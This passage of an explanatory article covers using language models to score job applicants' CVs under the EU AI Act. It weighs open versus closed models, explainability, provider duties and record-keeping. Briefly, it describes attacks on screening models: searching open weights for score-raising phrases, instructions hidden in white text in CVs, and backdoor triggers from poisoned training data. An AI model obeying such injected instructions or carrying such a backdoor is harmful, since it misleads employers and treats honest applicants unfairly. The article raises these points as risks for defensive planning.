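With an open-weight model that scores without written reasoning, the vendor can get the probability that a CV passes from one run. With only the printed scores, the vendor has to estimate it from repeated runs. If the true probability is 5%, there is a 21% chance that the CV won't pass in any of 30 runs ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$), and the vendor might wrongly conclude that it could never have passed. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this, because a model has no direct access to its output probabilities.

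Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for "existence proofs", which show only that something happened at least once. A counterfactual about one past decision is close to an existence proof. If the edited CV repeatedly scores about 58 on the model version that gave the original 41, the vendor has shown that the edit would have raised the score, even if a later version behaves differently. A closed model is much less suitable for promising an applicant that the same change will help next year. Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models entirely for research on a model's internal mechanisms.

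### Who becomes the provider

The choice between open and closed weights doesn't determine who has a provider's duties for the screening tool. An employer meets the definition of a provider in Article 3(3) of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*) if its IT department writes a program that sends CVs to an API and returns scores, even if only its own recruiters use the program. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer must manage risks, write the technical documentation, assess the tool's compliance and register it, as well as fulfil a deployer's duties.

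An employer that buys a tool can later become a provider in any of three ways listed in Article 25(1). The first is putting its "name or trademark on a high-risk AI system" already on the market (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*). For example, a recruitment agency would become a provider if it sold the vendor's tool under its own brand, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.

A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its compliance assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. An employer that replaced the language model in a bought tool with an open-weight one, perhaps to get better explanations, could well become the provider. It would do better to ask the vendor to make the change.

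The last way is to change the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a recruiter pastes 400 CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The employer's role may depend on how the chatbot's maker describes the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system presented as suitable for almost anything as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the chatbot assessing candidates. In that case the chatbot is already high-risk, its maker is the provider, and the employer is normally just the deployer.

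An employer that uses a chatbot for hiring may become its provider if the maker has clearly excluded that use. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help the new provider with information and technical access, but not if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties without a right to that help.

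It isn't settled whether typing an unusual request into a chatbot "modifies" its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidance on substantial modification. Until these appear, an employer can avoid the question by forbidding recruiters to use general chatbots to rank applicants.

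### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A company that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of a general-purpose model, with the documentation and copyright duties that this involves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if

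$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Hiring tools fall far below this threshold. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model with 27 billion weights on 5,000 past decisions of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, that takes about $4.9 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its training compute is $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about 170,000 times as much. The vendor would need around 830 million past decisions to reach the threshold.

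If the vendor doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times what this vendor used. Companies that cross the threshold have to document only their modification. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* likewise treats a company that does modest fine-tuning as the provider of its system, not of the model.

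The Commission adds that when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's API, control of the weights may help determine who modified the model. The provider keeps the weights, so the customer arguably isn't the modifier.

Using an open-weight model can leave a vendor with the model provider's duties. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission considers whoever builds the model into a system for the EU to be the model's provider, even without fine-tuning. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, released in 2024, excludes the EU. A vendor that used such a model in the EU would lack the training records needed to fulfil the provider's duties, and would probably breach the licence as well.

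### Four set-ups for the same CVs

An employer can buy a screening product or build its own on one of three kinds of model access.

| | Bought product | Own tool, closed API | Own tool, open-weight model at a host | Own tool, open-weight model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible explanation methods | Whatever the vendor offers, ideally rescoring edited CVs | Editing inputs; self-explanations; sometimes probabilities | The same, with full reasoning text if the host returns it; internal methods on a downloaded copy | All except those that need the original training data |
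| Rescoring a CV a year later | If the vendor still has the version | If the provider still offers the version | Yes with saved weights, but the host's configuration may have differed | Yes with saved weights, software and settings |
| Employer's role | Deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer |
| Documentation received | Instructions for use | Documentation for companies that build on the model | The same, or only public information if the model is exempt | The same, or only public information if the model is exempt |
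| Main costs | Licence fee | Fee per token; compliance | Fee per token; compliance | Hardware and staff; compliance |
| Skills needed | Interpreting scores and tests | Programming, statistical testing, compliance | The same, plus checking the host's configuration | The same, plus running a model securely; research skills for internal methods |

Building a tool instead of buying one adds far more legal work for an employer than switching from a closed to an open-weight model. A small employer that wants better explanations should probably first look for a vendor that lets it rescore CVs, because if it built its own tool, it would take on all the provider's duties.

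A vendor is a provider whichever option it chooses, so it can compare the three right-hand columns on other grounds. A hosted open-weight model is a good option because the vendor doesn't have to buy hardware and can take the same weights elsewhere if the host drops the model. Michaelov and colleagues mention Hugging Face as a hosting service that also returns log-probabilities. The vendor should still ask whether the host compresses the model, and run a fixed set of CVs every month to detect changes.

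Exempt open-source models come with less documentation, but the vendor should still get some. The Commission expects developers who rely on the exemption to publish at least the model's capabilities, limitations, and input and output types, along with the information others need to integrate the model. The Commission also sets strict conditions for the licence. For example, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if companies with more than a certain number of users need an additional licence.

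Whether in-house hosting saves money depends mainly on volume. If a server costs $F$ per month, a CV takes $t$ tokens and an API charges $c$ per token, the server becomes cheaper above

$$n = \frac{F}{c\,t}$$

runs per month. Assume a server at €1,500 a month, 2,000 tokens per run and an API price of €1 per million tokens. The break-even point is then 750,000 runs, which is far more than most employers need for scoring alone. But a vendor that tested every applicant with six versions of the CV and 30 runs each would reach it with about 4,200 applicants. These prices are only illustrative, and they leave out staff, who may well cost more than the server.

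### Reasons to prefer a closed model

The strongest closed models can do things that open-weight models can't, and a tool that misreads CVs is bad even if its errors are easy to explain. But the advantage varies by task, and Michaelov and colleagues advise against choosing a closed model on reported performance alone. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested four closed and five open-weight models on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions. Two of the closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, committed to unsafe actions three to five times as often as the other seven models and didn't score higher overall. On 42.1% of the questions, no model answered correctly.

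Applying a hiring rubric is very different from choosing a treatment, so a vendor needs its own comparison. Suppose it tests both kinds of model on 200 past CVs that experienced recruiters have reassessed. The closed model agrees with the recruiters on 168 and the open-weight model on 160. On 24 CVs, only one model agrees with the recruiters, and on 16 of these it is the closed model. If both models were equally likely to agree with the recruiters, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the vendor has no good evidence that the closed model is better. It would need to test more CVs, and should also check that the recruiters' assessments are fair.

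*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) also points out that published weights help attackers design better attacks. A CV-writing service that knew which open-weight model a CV-screening vendor used could run the same weights and search for phrases that raise a CV's score. The vendor can make this harder by keeping its prompt and any fine-tuned weights private. Applicants can also attack closed models by trial and error, or by hiding instructions in white text in a CV.

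Zingg and colleagues also warn that users can easily strip the safety training from an open-weight model, and that developers can't force them to filter its output. Both concerns are serious for the public release of powerful models, but they matter less here because applicants don't control the copy that scores them and the vendor can filter that copy's output.

The lack of simple, reliable fixes for open-weight models is a bigger concern. If researchers discover that a phrase manipulates a model, the provider of a closed model can update it for all customers, while the vendor of an open-weight tool has to learn of the problem and deal with it itself. But an update to a closed model may also change the scores of honest applicants, so the vendor has to repeat its tests with either kind of model.

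Publishing the weights doesn't prove that a model is trustworthy. A few poisoned documents in the training data can create a hidden response to some trigger, and most developers of open-weight models don't release the data. Fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus come with their data and training code, but there is too much data to inspect thoroughly. Training also isn't exactly repeatable, so even an expert can't easily confirm that the published data produced the published weights. Users of closed models have to trust the developer even more, because they also rely on it to serve the advertised model through the API. With open weights, the vendor can at least confirm that it is running the copy it tested by checking the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents.

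Most employers lack the hardware and expertise to use a model's internals. Research services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the US and eDIF in Europe reduce the hardware problem by giving researchers free access to the activations of widely used open-weight models. Using them still takes expertise, and a vendor would need a legal basis to upload real applicants' CVs. For ordinary requests, the practical benefits of open weights are that the model stays available and returns full probabilities. Probes and patching are useful mainly when someone disputes how the model works.

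### Letting a formula make the decision

A company can avoid much of the problem by not letting the language model judge applicants at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. For CVs, the language model would only extract facts, and a short formula would turn them into a score:

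$$\text{score} = 20D + 5\min(Y, 10) + 6\min(P, 5)$$

$D$ is 1 if the applicant has a relevant degree and 0 otherwise, $Y$ is years of relevant experience, and $P$ is the number of projects managed. An applicant with the degree, three years of experience and one project gets 20 + 15 + 6 = 41. The same applicant with eight years and two projects would get 72. The employer can give the exact reasons for a score without running any tests, and the result stays the same after the language model is retired if the employer has kept the extracted facts.

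The explanation is also easier to check, because the applicant can see, for example, that the tool found one project when the CV describes three. Such errors will be fairly common. If the model gets each of the three facts right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 14% of CVs will have at least one mistake. The vendor should show the recruiter each extracted fact beside the sentence it came from, and test whether the model counts experience by the same standard for different groups.

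The formula may also miss strengths that a good reader would notice, such as an unusual project that shows the right skills. It isn't automatically fair, either. It has no term for career gaps, but it counts years of experience, and parents who took leave may have fewer. An employer can at least see that rule and debate it before using it.

Even with the formula, the tool remains under the AI Act's high-risk rules because it still evaluates candidates. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption in Article 6(3) may be narrower than many providers expect and brings its own obligations. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions also apply to a simple formula.

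### What to record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't explicitly require a CV tool to store its prompt or model version. An employer that wants to explain scores later should make sure the tool keeps at least the following for each application.

| Record | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original file and the text the tool extracted | Shows whether the software dropped a page |
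| Prompt | Full wording, rubric and job description | Shows whether an instruction counted against gaps |
| Model version | Dated version, or the hash of the weights; host and compression | Identifies the model to test |
| Settings | Token selection, reasoning setting, random seed, software version | Allows the vendor to repeat the run as closely as possible |
| Output | Raw answer, score and date; probabilities and reasoning if available | Preserves evidence that the vendor may be unable to recreate |
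| Human decision | Cut-off, whether anyone opened the CV, and the recruiter's reasons | Shows how much the score contributed |

Recruiters should write their reasons in their own words when they decide. If a recruiter pastes in the tool's text about project management, nobody can tell from the record whether a person made an independent judgement. If nobody opened the CV, the recruiter should record that.

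At 50 kilobytes per application, 400 records take up only 20 megabytes. Deciding how long to keep them is harder, because they contain personal data that the employer can't store indefinitely. A sensible period would cover both the six months that the AI Act normally requires for logs and the time applicants have to bring a discrimination claim in the relevant country. If the employer deletes the CV but keeps the score, it won't be able to find out why the applicant received that score.

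### What to put in the contract

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the chain of companies behind an AI system is often more complex than the roles in the Act. A CV tool might involve a model developer, a hosting firm, a vendor and a recruitment agency. The written agreement required by Article 25(4) covers suppliers of services as well as models, so a vendor that rents an open-weight model from a hosting firm should expect to need an agreement with that firm.

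An employer buying a tool should ask its vendor for:

- a set number of test scores per complaint, on the version that scored the applicant
- answers quickly enough for the employer to meet the GDPR's one-month deadline
- notice of any change to the model, prompt or host, with test results from before and after the change
- a set of standard tests on recent applicants before a model retires, if the vendor can't keep the old version
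- access to the records above, including after the contract ends
- permission to give the prompt to a court or authority that asks for it
- evidence that any reasons the tool prints match measured effects, or an option to switch them off

If the vendor relies on the model's provider or a hosting firm for access to the model, it can promise to keep the old version available only if that company's contract promises the same. If the vendor has downloaded the weights, it can keep the promise itself by storing them and the old software needed to run them.
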